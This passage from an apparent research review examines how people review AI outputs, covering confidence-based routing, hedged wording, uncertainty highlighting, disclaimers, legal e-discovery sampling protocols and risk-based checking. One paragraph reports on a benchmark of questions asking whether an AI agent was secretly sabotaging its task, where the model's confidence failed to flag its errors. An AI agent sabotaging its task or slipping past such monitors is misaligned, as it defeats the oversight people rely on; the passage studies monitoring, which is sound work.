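Jain and colleagues then gave the workers material from the AI to help them. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict, with or without its confidence, helped when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, workers were less accurate than they were alone. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, and made no significant difference when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). When workers had only the search results and quotes for the uncertain sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

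That advantage disappeared in a later round. Workers without AI help had improved to 82.7% across all the sentences, perhaps through practice or because the better workers kept coming back. Evidence no longer helped them, and the display with the AI's verdict and confidence made them do worse. Routing still beat the AI alone, at 90.3%. A company that tests a review screen on new staff may need to test it again after a few months.

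*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit on a wider set of questions, including science problems, long documents and spotting deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of 952 test questions, and the majority vote of online workers was right on 49.9%. The best rule for routing questions between the AI and people reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the AI alone. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor indicator of which ones.

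The researchers also gave people the questions on which the AI was least confident, along with its two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, even though these were the questions where an independent opinion was most needed.

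However, the suggestions did not clearly lower accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong. Participants answered 24.6% of those correctly with the suggestions and 19.3% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The questions were hard for non-experts, and most people would have been wrong anyway. Specialists might have done better. This was over-reliance by the usual definition, but the larger problem was that the system had sent questions to people who couldn't answer them.

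Routing failed most clearly on the three sets of questions about deception, where the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In one set, which asked whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its task, the model was wrong about 40% of the time while remaining confident. Recalibration can't fix this, because changing the confidence numbers doesn't reveal which answers are wrong. A company that wants people to catch an AI's deception or sabotage should not rely on the AI's own confidence to choose which cases people review.

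### Results across hundreds of experiments

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. It measured differences with Hedges' $g$, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. This lets researchers compare results measured on different scales, such as essay marks and diagnostic accuracy. A $g$ of zero means no difference.

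| Comparison | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **People with AI against people alone** | 0.64 | 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61) |
| **People with AI against the better of people or AI alone** | −0.23 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.53 means the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But people with AI did worse, on average, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI and almost entirely different studies, so the pattern is not limited to chatbots.

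Agarwal's second-stage participants fit this pattern too. The AI's probability helped them, but they beat the AI only when it decided the cases it was confident about. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results in experiments that divided the work between people and AI. They did not design the comparison to show cause and effect, though, and the experiments that divided the work may differ from the others in other ways.

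Results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages can't predict how a particular product will perform. The negative figure may be slightly too negative, because picking the better of two scores favours whichever was raised by chance. It shrank to −0.20 when the researchers removed outliers. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step.

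The comparison with AI alone uses only 171 of the 1,955 results. Most of the other studies can show that AI helped people, but not whether people using AI did better than the AI alone.

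## Uncertainty marked in chatbot answers

Agarwal's fact-checkers saw one probability for each statement. A chatbot usually replies with several paragraphs, in which some claims are much better supported than others, and it seldom gives probabilities. Readers have to judge how much to believe from other confidence cues, such as the chatbot's wording or marks that the interface adds to the text.

### Wording as a confidence cue

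"It's definitely Tarawa" and "I think it's Tarawa" give the same answer, but a reader is more likely to check the second. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested how well such phrases match a model's accuracy and how people respond to them. They told three models, since superseded, to answer about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in five languages and to include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. Across languages, 15% of the answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave in the most confident terms were wrong, compared with 49% for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model.

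GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded certain. The two Llama models were about equally accurate whichever phrase they used, so their wording was almost no help in judging whether an answer was correct.

Rathi and colleagues then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages (French, German and Japanese) and gave each person 60 hard geography questions, half of them in English. Participants saw only the opening words of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

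| Language | Confident GPT-4o answers that were wrong | Confident replies people relied on | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| **French** | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| **German** | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.6% |
| **Japanese** | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

The last column multiplies the other two. Out of 100 confident answers in Japanese, about 15 would be wrong, and people would accept about 12 of those. This assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. Participants never saw the answers, so they couldn't tell which were wrong, but someone reading a full reply would spot some mistakes. The error rates also come from academic test questions, not geography trivia.

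GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do, but participants were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than on one in English. This is presumably because a polite "I think" is so common in Japanese that it conveys little doubt. A hedge that makes people more careful in English may therefore have no effect after translation, which makes this the most useful result for anyone who sells a product in several countries.

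An answer that doesn't express uncertainty still affects how much people rely on it. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones, and that models rarely express doubt unless asked. Most chatbot answers are therefore worded very persuasively by default.

The wording of a hedge also affects how much people rely on an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Kim, Liao and colleagues gave people an AI search engine for medical questions. Answers that began "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on the AI when it was wrong. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Readers may take the impersonal version to mean that experts disagree, which is no reason to doubt the chatbot in particular.

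### Marks on words, arguments or the whole answer

A hedge at the start of a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. Software can now estimate uncertainty for each word or each step of an argument, and the extra detail seems likely to help people check. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 US residents who had university degrees but no medical job.

Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of an answer that GPT-4o mini had written in advance. It was right on four questions and wrong on four. Participants could open the links in the answer or search Google in a panel on the same screen. Everyone saw the same answers, but three of the four groups also saw one of these displays of uncertainty:

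| Where the uncertainty appeared | What people saw | Where the scores came from |
|---|---|---|
| **Single words** | Red shading, darker for more doubtful words | The probability the model gave each word as it wrote |
| **Relations between claims** | A diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a score | The model's own rating of each part, adjusted afterwards |
| **Whole answer** | A bar showing one score | The model's own rating of the answer |

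The fourth group, the control group, saw no marks. With 48 people in each group, the results were as follows.

| | No marks | Single words | Relations | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreed with the AI** | 67.4% | 73.0% | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| **Agreed when it was right** | 82.7% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 76.6% |
| **Agreed when it was wrong** | 51.7% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 55.1% |
| **Confidence in own answer (1 to 5)** | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.09 |
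| **Final answer correct** | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |

Marking doubtful words raised people's agreement with the AI by about six percentage points both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the marks didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People's accuracy stayed the same because the AI was wrong half the time, and the extra right answers and extra mistakes cancelled out. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, the same shifts would have raised accuracy by nearly five points, but only because people agreed with it more often.

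Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that red shading on particular words provides "local reassurance". Readers may well take the unshaded words as approved. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, and others called it "visual noise".

The shading also reflects the probability the model gave each word, not whether the word is true, and few readers would know this. If "often" and "usually" would fit equally well, the model gives each a fairly low probability, so the one it writes may turn red although nothing is wrong. A false drug dose can stay unmarked if the model gave it a high probability.

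The diagram and the single score instead lowered people's confidence in their own answers without changing how often they agreed with the AI. Lower confidence was probably justified, since participants rated their confidence above 4 out of 5 on average while getting about a third of the questions wrong. It did not improve their answers, but the experiment only let them answer yes or no. In a product with a button for passing a case to a specialist, a less confident reviewer might use it more often, although Marcoccia and colleagues' results suggest that few people say they are unsure once they have read an AI's answer.

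The three displays differ not only in level of detail but also in their graphics and how they estimate uncertainty, so the results may reflect a bar working differently from a diagram. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic, because each level of detail needs its own method. They also left most of the scores uncalibrated, as current systems often do, and better-calibrated scores might have led to better decisions. Many participants already knew that chatbots make things up, which left less room for any display to make them more careful.

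### A disclaimer, highlighting and an implied answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared word highlighting with two other ways of presenting advice. They asked 400 online participants to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, and to estimate the number of chickpeas in one photographed jar and jellybeans in another. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again, and could earn a bonus for a correct answer at either stage.

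The researchers prepared good and bad advice for every question and chose at random which version each person saw. One group saw the advice unchanged. The others saw it with a disclaimer urging them to verify it, with the uncertain words highlighted, or as reasoning about the question that left them to work out the implied answer.

The changes reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, because people also followed less of the good advice. The three designs fared differently:

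| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| **Disclaimer** | Improved appropriate reliance on the logic questions but not on the jars |
| **Highlighted words** | Had the least effect on reliance, and people's opinions of the advice got worse |
| **Implied answer** | Helped people stick to their own judgment on both tasks, but took them much longer |

Highlighting did little in Bo's experiment but raised agreement in the medical one, possibly because Bo's participants already had their own answers before they saw the highlighting. The medical participants did not, so they had less to compare the AI's answer with. The logic questions also depend on the whole argument, so a highlighted word gives little idea of whether the conclusion follows.

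Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well. In some settings it rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after a good decision. Bo and colleagues conclude that system designers may have to decide which mistake matters more for the task, since a change that reduces one tends to increase the other.

Highlighting has helped people catch AI errors in at least one setting. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* reports two online experiments on shopping for a product with AI search. People over-relied on wrong information from the AI, but in the second experiment colour-coded highlights helped them detect errors and make more accurate decisions. The highlights may have helped because a doubtful fact about a product is easy to look up once it is marked, unlike a doubtful step in a logic puzzle.

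People may like highlights for reasons unrelated to catching errors. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025), showing scores for how factual each phrase was increased participants' trust in the system. The added trust is useful if the scores are accurate, but users who can't judge the scores may trust the system more even when they are inaccurate.

### When the cue is wrong

A mark can help only if it appears more often on wrong outputs than on right ones. Poelitz and colleagues varied this in their puzzle experiment, in which 210 participants judged an AI's moves and only one of the five groups could see the board. In three of the groups, the AI's message described the piece it had placed. One of these groups saw only that description. For the second, the researchers used the right answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the third, they added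 the same hedges wherever the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty was high, which is the only way a real product could place them.

| | Description only | Hedges on real errors | Hedges from the AI's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted right moves** | 78.6% | 73.7% | 60.1% |
| **Accepted wrong moves** | 57.1% | 36.4% | 50.2% |
| **Difference** | 21.5 points | 37.3 points | 10.0 points |

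Hedges on real errors made people much better at telling right moves from wrong ones, about as good as participants who could see the board. Hedges based on the AI's own estimate mainly made people reject more right moves. When such a hedge fell on a right move, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. The gap between 10.0 and 21.5 points could be due to chance, so these hedges may have been useless rather than harmful, but they were clearly worse than hedges on real errors.

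The cause was the AI's estimate of its own uncertainty, not the wording of the hedge. On the moves in the experiment, that estimate was no better than chance at separating correct moves from mistakes. About 69% of the moves the AI hedged were mistakes, compared with about 64% of all its moves.

Errors are much rarer in most products, which makes a weak cue even less useful. Let $e$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $h$ the share of wrong outputs that get a mark, and $f$ the share of right outputs that get one. The chance that a marked output is wrong is

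$$\frac{e\,h}{e\,h + (1-e)\,f}$$

Poelitz and colleagues calculated that hedging whenever a model's uncertainty was above its median would mark 57% to 68% of wrong moves and 41% to 48% of right ones, depending on the model. If hedges marked 60% of wrong outputs and 45% of right ones, and 5% of all outputs were wrong, a marked output would have a 6.6% chance of being wrong and an unmarked one 3.7%. A reviewer who checked every marked output would check 46% of all outputs and see 60% of the errors, which is only a little better than checking the same number at random.

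A company can measure $h$ and $f$ before it shows users any marks, by running its uncertainty estimate on outputs that it already knows to be right or wrong. This costs far less than an experiment with people. It also shows whether the estimate can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which calibration alone does not. If an AI is right 70% of the time and shows 70% on every answer, the number is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong.

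### When the cue replaces checking

Even an accurate cue can do harm if people rely on it instead of checking for themselves. In the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, participants who saw the diagram of claims and arguments clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the control group, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The other two displays had no clear effect on either behavior.

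Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that participants used the diagram for "internal verification", inspecting the AI's reasoning and scores instead of an outside source. But the same model generated the answer, the arguments and the scores, so if it is wrong about a disease, all three may be consistent with each other and still wrong. Lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had cited were real were also checking the model against its own output.

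The drop in checking may be less worrying than it looks, though, because the diagram seems to have cut searching mainly where the AI was right and a search was least needed. People with the diagram searched the web on 15.7% of the questions the AI got right and 33.9% of those it got wrong. The control group searched on 34.2% of questions overall, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. People with the diagram also accepted wrong answers no more often than the control group.

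The published figures for link clicks change in the same direction, but they can't all be right. The paper gives 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, yet reports an average of 31.8%, which is higher than both. The size of the drop in link clicks is therefore uncertain.

The stronger reason to worry is that no cue catches everything. An experiment by MIT and the consultancy Accenture dealt with this problem in ordinary office work. As Chakraborty (2024), in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, describes it, 140 Accenture research staff had 70 hours to write two executive summaries using text from ChatGPT. Stackpole, in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, explains the marks that an experimental tool added to the text:

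| Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **Purple** | Matches the prompt, internal databases or public information |
| **Orange** | Possibly untrue, so consider removing or replacing it |
| **Blue** | In the prompt but missing from the AI's text, listed below it |

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* compares three groups. One saw errors, omissions and text with nothing wrong in it highlighted in different colours, another saw only the marks for errors and omissions, and a third saw no highlighting. Using all three colours helped people find errors and omissions but slowed them down. Two colours gave the best balance of accuracy and speed, and some friction improved accuracy without significantly increasing the time. This suggests that the purple marks, which covered the text with nothing wrong in it, took time to read and added little.

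The tool left some errors unmarked, and people may have missed more of those because they were following the colours. Chakraborty and Stackpole both report an overall improvement, but neither separates marked errors from unmarked ones, so a large gain on marked errors could hide a loss on the rest.

A little arithmetic shows when that loss would matter. Let $m$ be the share of errors that get a mark, $d_1$ the detection rate for marked errors, $d_0$ the rate for unmarked errors, and $d$ the rate when there are no marks at all. Marks help overall when

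$$m\,d_1 + (1-m)\,d_0 > d$$

Suppose reviewers catch 40% of errors when an answer has no uncertainty marks. With marks, they catch 70% of the marked errors but only 20% of the others, because they skim the unmarked text. The marks help only if they cover more than 40% of the errors. Below that, reviewers catch fewer errors than they would without marks, even if every mark is correct.

The puzzle experiment provides some evidence on $d_0$. When the hedges came from the AI's own estimate, people accepted 62% of the wrong moves that had no hedge, compared with 56% of the same moves in the group that saw no hedges, a difference within chance. When the researchers placed the hedges on real errors, acceptance of the unhedged errors fell from 51% to 37%, so accurate hedges seem, if anything, to have made people more careful in general. But those participants judged every move one at a time, whereas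 someone skimming a ten-page report can skip the unmarked parts. Similarly, radiologists in the eye-tracking study looked less at cancers that the AI hadn't flagged.

A company could measure $d_0$ in its own product by counting marked and unmarked errors separately and comparing the unmarked ones with those in a group that sees no marks. Asking users is a poor substitute, because Accenture's staff gave the same answers in all three groups when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for, although the groups performed differently.

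### General disclaimers

The simplest cue is a permanent line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which requires no estimate of uncertainty and doesn't point to specific errors. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on whether people notice false information from chatbots, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, medical students used ChatGPT for a diagnostic task, and the standard warning did not change how much of its advice they took. In another, sources and a general disclaimer made people more sceptical of AI overall but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims.

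Warnings do sometimes help. In Bo's experiment, the disclaimer was the only design that improved appropriate reliance, though only on the logic questions. Bo and colleagues also cite a classroom study in which a warning reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance. A warning that someone sees for the first time, next to advice on a question they have just answered, may work better than one that has sat under the chat box for a year. Bo's participants saw only four pieces of advice, so we can't tell from the results how quickly people would stop reading the disclaimer.

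Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in warnings about particular weaknesses. In one study they reviewed, short descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three tasks. A warning like "this tool often confuses the financial year with the calendar year" gives a reviewer something specific to look for, unlike "check important information". But to write such a warning, the company must know its system's usual mistakes, and it may be able to fix them instead.

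Citing sources also helped in the reviewed experiments because it makes answers easier to check. Explanations without sources led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong.

A company may keep a general disclaimer for legal protection even if it has little effect on users, but Blanchard and colleagues think that protection is limited. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal disagreed and held Air Canada responsible for the misleading information the chatbot gave a customer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

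## Reviewing a random sample of outputs

Highlights and hedges direct people's checking well only if the uncertainty estimates behind them pick out the wrong outputs, and often they don't. Random sampling doesn't rely on such estimates, so errors stated confidently are as likely to be reviewed as hedged ones. Lawyers have used random samples for more than a decade to check software that sorts documents for lawsuits, and their disputes over the details have produced some unusually precise rules.

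### Documents the software sets aside

In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents that the other side requests. A large company may have millions of emails, so its lawyers often use software to find the relevant ones. Reviewers read some documents and mark each as relevant or not. The software learns from their decisions and sends them the unread documents it scores highest. The reviewers stop when few relevant documents are turning up, and nobody reads the rest.

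The other side will want to know the review's recall, meaning the share of all relevant documents that it found. Lawyers can estimate this by reading a random sample of the unread documents. Suppose people have found 45,000 relevant documents and the software has set aside 1,000,000 others unread. If a random sample of 2,000 unread documents contains 10 relevant ones, or 0.5%, the full 1,000,000 probably contain about 5,000. The review therefore found about 45,000 of 50,000 relevant documents, a recall of about 90%.

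This estimate rests on only ten documents, and another sample of 2,000 might have contained 6 or 15. The 95% confidence interval for the share of missed documents runs from about 0.24% to 0.92%, or 2,400 to 9,200 documents, so recall could be roughly 83% to 95%. A sample four times as large would roughly halve the width of that range. The size of the pile hardly matters, since 2,000 documents from a pile of ten million would measure the share about as precisely.

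Lawyers call the share of relevant documents in the unread pile the elusion rate. A low elusion rate doesn't guarantee a good review. If people had found only 5,000 relevant ones in this example, an elusion rate of 0.5% would mean they had missed half the relevant documents.

### The *Broiler Chicken* protocol

A random sample of the unread documents can't reveal mistakes reviewers made in the documents they read. If a reviewer opened a relevant email and marked it irrelevant, that email won't be in the sample. In January 2018, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois addressed this problem in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* by requiring a random sample from every group of documents, including those already read.

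| Group | Sample if software was used | Sample if people read everything |
|---|---|---|
| **People marked it relevant** | 500 | 500 |
| **People marked it irrelevant** | 500 | 2,500 |
| **Software excluded it, so nobody read it** | 2,000 | – |

The lawyers then mix the 3,000 documents together and hide which group each one came from and how it was marked before. A lawyer who knows the case marks them all from scratch. This blind re-review protects against a form of automation bias, because someone who knows that every document in the sample came from the reject pile will expect to find nothing relevant.

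To estimate recall, the lawyers scale each sample up to the size of its group. Let $N_1$, $N_2$ and $N_3$ be the sizes of the three groups, in the order of the table, and $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ the shares that the blind reviewer marked relevant. Then

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{N_1 r_1}{N_1 r_1 + N_2 r_2 + N_3 r_3}$$

*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of document-review specialists, uses an invented case to show how much the extra samples can matter.

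| | Marked relevant | Marked irrelevant | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Documents** | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| **Relevant in the sample** | 450 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 40 of 2,000 |
| **Estimated relevant documents** | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

A sample of the unread pile alone would put recall at 76% (250,000 out of 330,000). With all three samples, the estimate is 37% (225,000 out of 605,000).

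In that case 40% of the documents that people rejected were relevant, which would be very careless work. But ACEDS also cites a 2024 study in which Maura Grossman, the special master who wrote the protocol for the court, and four colleagues compared the two methods on a real collection. The sample of unread documents sometimes overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points. In one comparison it estimated recall at 91%, while the fuller sample estimated it at 55%. Judges in two later cases, one against Uber and one about insulin prices, rejected proposals to sample only the unread pile and ordered samples like those in *Broiler Chicken*. The article's author has advised the plaintiffs in both cases, so he has an interest in stricter checks, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

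The *Broiler Chicken* order sets no pass mark. It treats recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but the decision also depends on whether the missed documents are new and important or repeat what the other side already has. The other side can judge this because it receives a copy of each relevant document found in the sample, unless the document is legally privileged. A company that samples AI outputs could likewise record how serious each error is, because a 1% error rate is much more serious if the errors are wrong drug doses than if they are typing mistakes.

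The protocol covers only the documents left after any search terms had narrowed the collection. If search terms keep half of the relevant documents and the software then finds 70% of those, overall recall is only 35%. A product team can make the same mistake by sampling its AI's answers but not the requests a filter blocked beforehand.

### Checking generative AI in lawsuits

Lawyers now also use generative AI, which checks each document against written instructions instead of learning from examples that people have marked. Keeling's *Results Are In* describes a test by his law firm, Redgrave, on about 45,000 documents from a public archive. The firm compared a generative AI tool from the software company Relativity with a team of 24 people using the company's older software. A subject-matter expert marked a random sample without seeing the tool's or the team's results.

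| | Generative AI | Team with older software |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant documents found** | 88% | 64% |
| **Share of flagged documents that were relevant** | 29% | 39% |
| **Elusion rate** | 1% | 3% |
| **Human working time** | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that the team checked its work by sampling the documents its software had set aside, and reported that it had found 100% of the relevant material. But it had missed relevant documents that reviewers had read and wrongly marked irrelevant, and the software had then learned from those mistakes.

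The expert found only 73 relevant documents in a sample of 1,000, so the recall figures are rough. The 95% confidence intervals are about 78% to 93% for the AI and 53% to 74% for the team. The gap is still clear, but a test of one team on one set of documents can't show how other reviews would compare. Keeling also published his account on Relativity's website.

The expert may have made mistakes too. He later rechecked 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and the AI had marked relevant, this time seeing the AI's reasoning, and changed 10 to relevant and 6 to borderline. Keeling presents this as the AI helping an expert find what he had missed. Cameron objects that no second expert checked the changes, so nobody knows whether the AI corrected him or merely persuaded him. If it corrected him, his blind reading had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. Any sample judged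 by only one reviewer has this weakness. Having a second reviewer judge part of the sample blind would at least show how often two experts disagree.

Courts have only begun to rule on the use of generative AI to decide which documents are relevant to a case. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) noted early in the year that no authority had yet declared this reasonable. By the summer, Judge Laurel Beeler had ruled in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in which LinkedIn narrowed its documents with 25 search strings and then had Relativity's AI judge the relevance of those that remained. The plaintiffs wanted the AI to review every document and wanted to see LinkedIn's elusion estimates. Beeler refused both requests and applied the disclosure rules that already governed older software, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special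 Scrutiny* (2026). *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026), an article in the New York Law Journal, attributes LinkedIn's success to the process LinkedIn used with the AI, including sampling and validation.

Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* explains that, under the ruling, plaintiffs have to identify a specific deficiency before they can see such figures. This is awkward for them because a sample of the rejected documents is one of the few ways to discover a deficiency. Two days later, another judge in the same district ordered a party using older software to hand over a sample of the irrelevant documents in its training set. According to the software company DISCO, the opponent in that case had challenged a particular figure, and the parties had not agreed on disclosure rules.

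The parties in *James v. Cerebras*, a copyright case brought by authors against an AI chip company, settled the rules in advance. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that a party using AI must disclose its prompts and sample the documents that the AI rejected. The parties expect an elusion rate of no more than 3%. The sample must be large enough for a 95% confidence level and a margin of error of two percentage points. The usual formula for the sample size is

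$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

where $m$ is the margin of error and $p$ is the share being measured. Lawyers usually set $p$ at 50%, which gives the largest sample. With $m$ at 2% the sample is 2,401 documents, and with $m$ at 5% it is 385. This is why Twigger, in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, says that the tighter margin means reading about six times as many documents. Twigger would not have agreed to these terms, and suspects that the lawyers preferred them to fighting over each question in court.

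Even under the 3% limit, a pile of 1,000,000 rejected documents could contain 30,000 relevant ones. If the review had found 45,000 relevant documents, recall would then be 60%. The protocol also requires the parties to report recall, which is the more useful figure here.

### Why a sample catches few errors

Lawyers use these samples to judge whether the review was good enough, and they continue the review if it wasn't. The samples are not meant to find every missing document. Companies that introduce random checks of AI outputs sometimes expect the checks themselves to stop errors, which they mostly can't do.

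Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong, and reviewers check a random 5%. Those 500 outputs will contain about 10 errors. If the reviewers' detection rate is 60%, they will catch about 6, and the other 194 will escape. In general, the expected number of errors caught is

$$s\,d\,E$$

where $s$ is the share of outputs reviewed, $d$ the detection rate and $E$ the number of errors. Better reviewers help only a little, since even perfect ones would catch 10.

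The six errors are more useful as a measurement. Six in 500 is 1.2%, and dividing that by the detection rate gives an estimated error rate of 2%. Because of chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.4%, or roughly 70 to 440 errors in the whole batch. A company that assumed its reviewers noticed everything would estimate 120 errors instead of 200, so it needs to know the detection rate. "Testing reviewers with planted errors" explains how to measure it.

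The estimate protects people only if the company acts when it is too high. The company could decide in advance to hold back and check the whole batch if the estimated error rate is above 1.5%. At the same detection rate, reviewers would then catch about 120 of the 200 errors. Without such a rule, 194 errors would still go out.

Software teams could use the *Broiler Chicken* design to find out how many errors get through their review of AI-written code. They would take random samples of the changes a developer had read closely, those a developer had approved after a glance, and those only an AI had checked. Another developer would review them all without knowing how each had been checked. This would show which kind of approval lets the most errors through, which the surveys described under "Programmers approving a coding agent's actions" can't show.

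### Choosing outputs by risk

If the aim is to catch errors, people should check the outputs most likely to be wrong or most harmful if wrong. This is called risk-based review. Choosing outputs by the AI's confidence (see "Fact-checkers shown the AI's probability") is one form of it. In the example of 10,000 outputs, suppose a risk score puts half the errors among the 500 outputs it rates riskiest.

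| How reviewers spend 500 checks | Errors caught | What the company learns about unchecked outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **All at random** | 6 | An estimate of their error rate |
| **The 500 riskiest** | 60 | Nothing |
| **The 400 riskiest, plus 100 at random from the rest** | 55 | A rough estimate that improves with each batch |

Risk-based review catches ten times as many errors as random review for the same work. If the 400 riskiest outputs contain 90 errors, as assumed in the last row, keeping a share of the review random means the company catches about five fewer errors per batch.

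The company needs that share because the errors found among risky outputs don't show how many errors the others contain. If reviewers caught 60 errors in March and only 30 in June, the AI might have improved, or a new version might be making mistakes of a kind that the score rates as safe, so that more errors are escaping. The company can only tell which is true by checking a random sample of low-risk outputs. The hundred checks in a single batch are too few to answer this, since reviewers would usually find one error or none. After 50 batches the company would have 5,000 random checks, enough to put the error rate among low-risk outputs between about 0.8% and 1.6%.

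*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how unreliable a risk score can be. Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions and output format. The versions were almost equally accurate, with 68.2% to 70.3% of labels matching those of human coders. But when Yorke sent every answer with a score below 0.99 to a person, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% depending on the version. The difference came largely from how the software extracted the score. Some versions made the AI write out its reasoning first, and the software could then read the score from a word that came before the final answer. A manager who saw only the flagged share might wrongly conclude that one version was far riskier than another.

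Disagreement between versions is another common sign of risk, but it missed many errors. All eight versions gave the same label on 191 questions where the human coders had chosen a different one. Yorke's standard version disagreed with the coders on about 365 questions, so sending people only the questions on which the versions disagreed would have missed just over half of those. Some of the human labels may be wrong, but probably not enough to account for all 191.

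### When people can stop checking

A random sample can also show that an AI has become good enough to leave unchecked. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who receives a draft from an AI and decides how long to check it. The model measures every cost in minutes:

| Symbol | Meaning | Lijo's example |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ | Chance that the draft contains an error | – |
| $\kappa$ | Average time needed to find an error that is there | 5 minutes |
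| $R$ | Time needed to repair an error once found | 10 minutes |
| $c$ | Later cost of an error that escapes | 600 minutes |

After $V$ minutes of checking, the worker has found an existing error with probability $1-e^{-V/\kappa}$. Finding it saves $c-R$ minutes, the later cost less the repair. At the start of the check, each minute has a chance of about $q/\kappa$ of revealing an error, so it is worth about $q(c-R)/\kappa$ minutes. Checking is worth starting only if this is more than the one minute it takes, which means that $q$ has to be above the break-even error rate

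$$q^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

With Lijo's numbers, this rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the AI's error rate is higher, the worker should stop checking after $\kappa\ln(q/q^{\dagger})$ minutes, because each minute of checking without finding an error makes it less likely that one remains. That is about 12 minutes for an AI that is wrong 10% of the time and about 4 minutes for one that is wrong 2% of the time.

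In this model, a worker who follows the rule lets errors through at the break-even rate $q^{\dagger}$ as long as the AI's own error rate is higher. Within that range, a better AI saves time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate. Making errors easier to find does improve accuracy, because it lowers $\kappa$ and therefore $q^{\dagger}$.

To stop checking, a company has to know that $q$ is below $q^{\dagger}$, and it can learn this only from drafts that people have checked. If $k$ random drafts all turn out to be correct, the chance of that happening with an error rate of $q$ is $(1-q)^k$. The company can be 95% confident that the rate is below $q^{\dagger}$ once this chance falls to 5% at $q^{\dagger}$, which requires

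$$k \ge \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-q^{\dagger})} \approx \frac{3}{q^{\dagger}}$$

At 0.85%, this is 352 consecutive drafts without an error. The number depends heavily on what an escaped error costs. The rows below keep Lijo's values for $\kappa$ and $R$.

| Later cost of an escaped error | Break-even error rate | Error-free checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| **1 hour** | 10% | 29 |
| **10 hours** | 0.85% | 352 |
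| **100 hours** | 0.083% | 3,588 |

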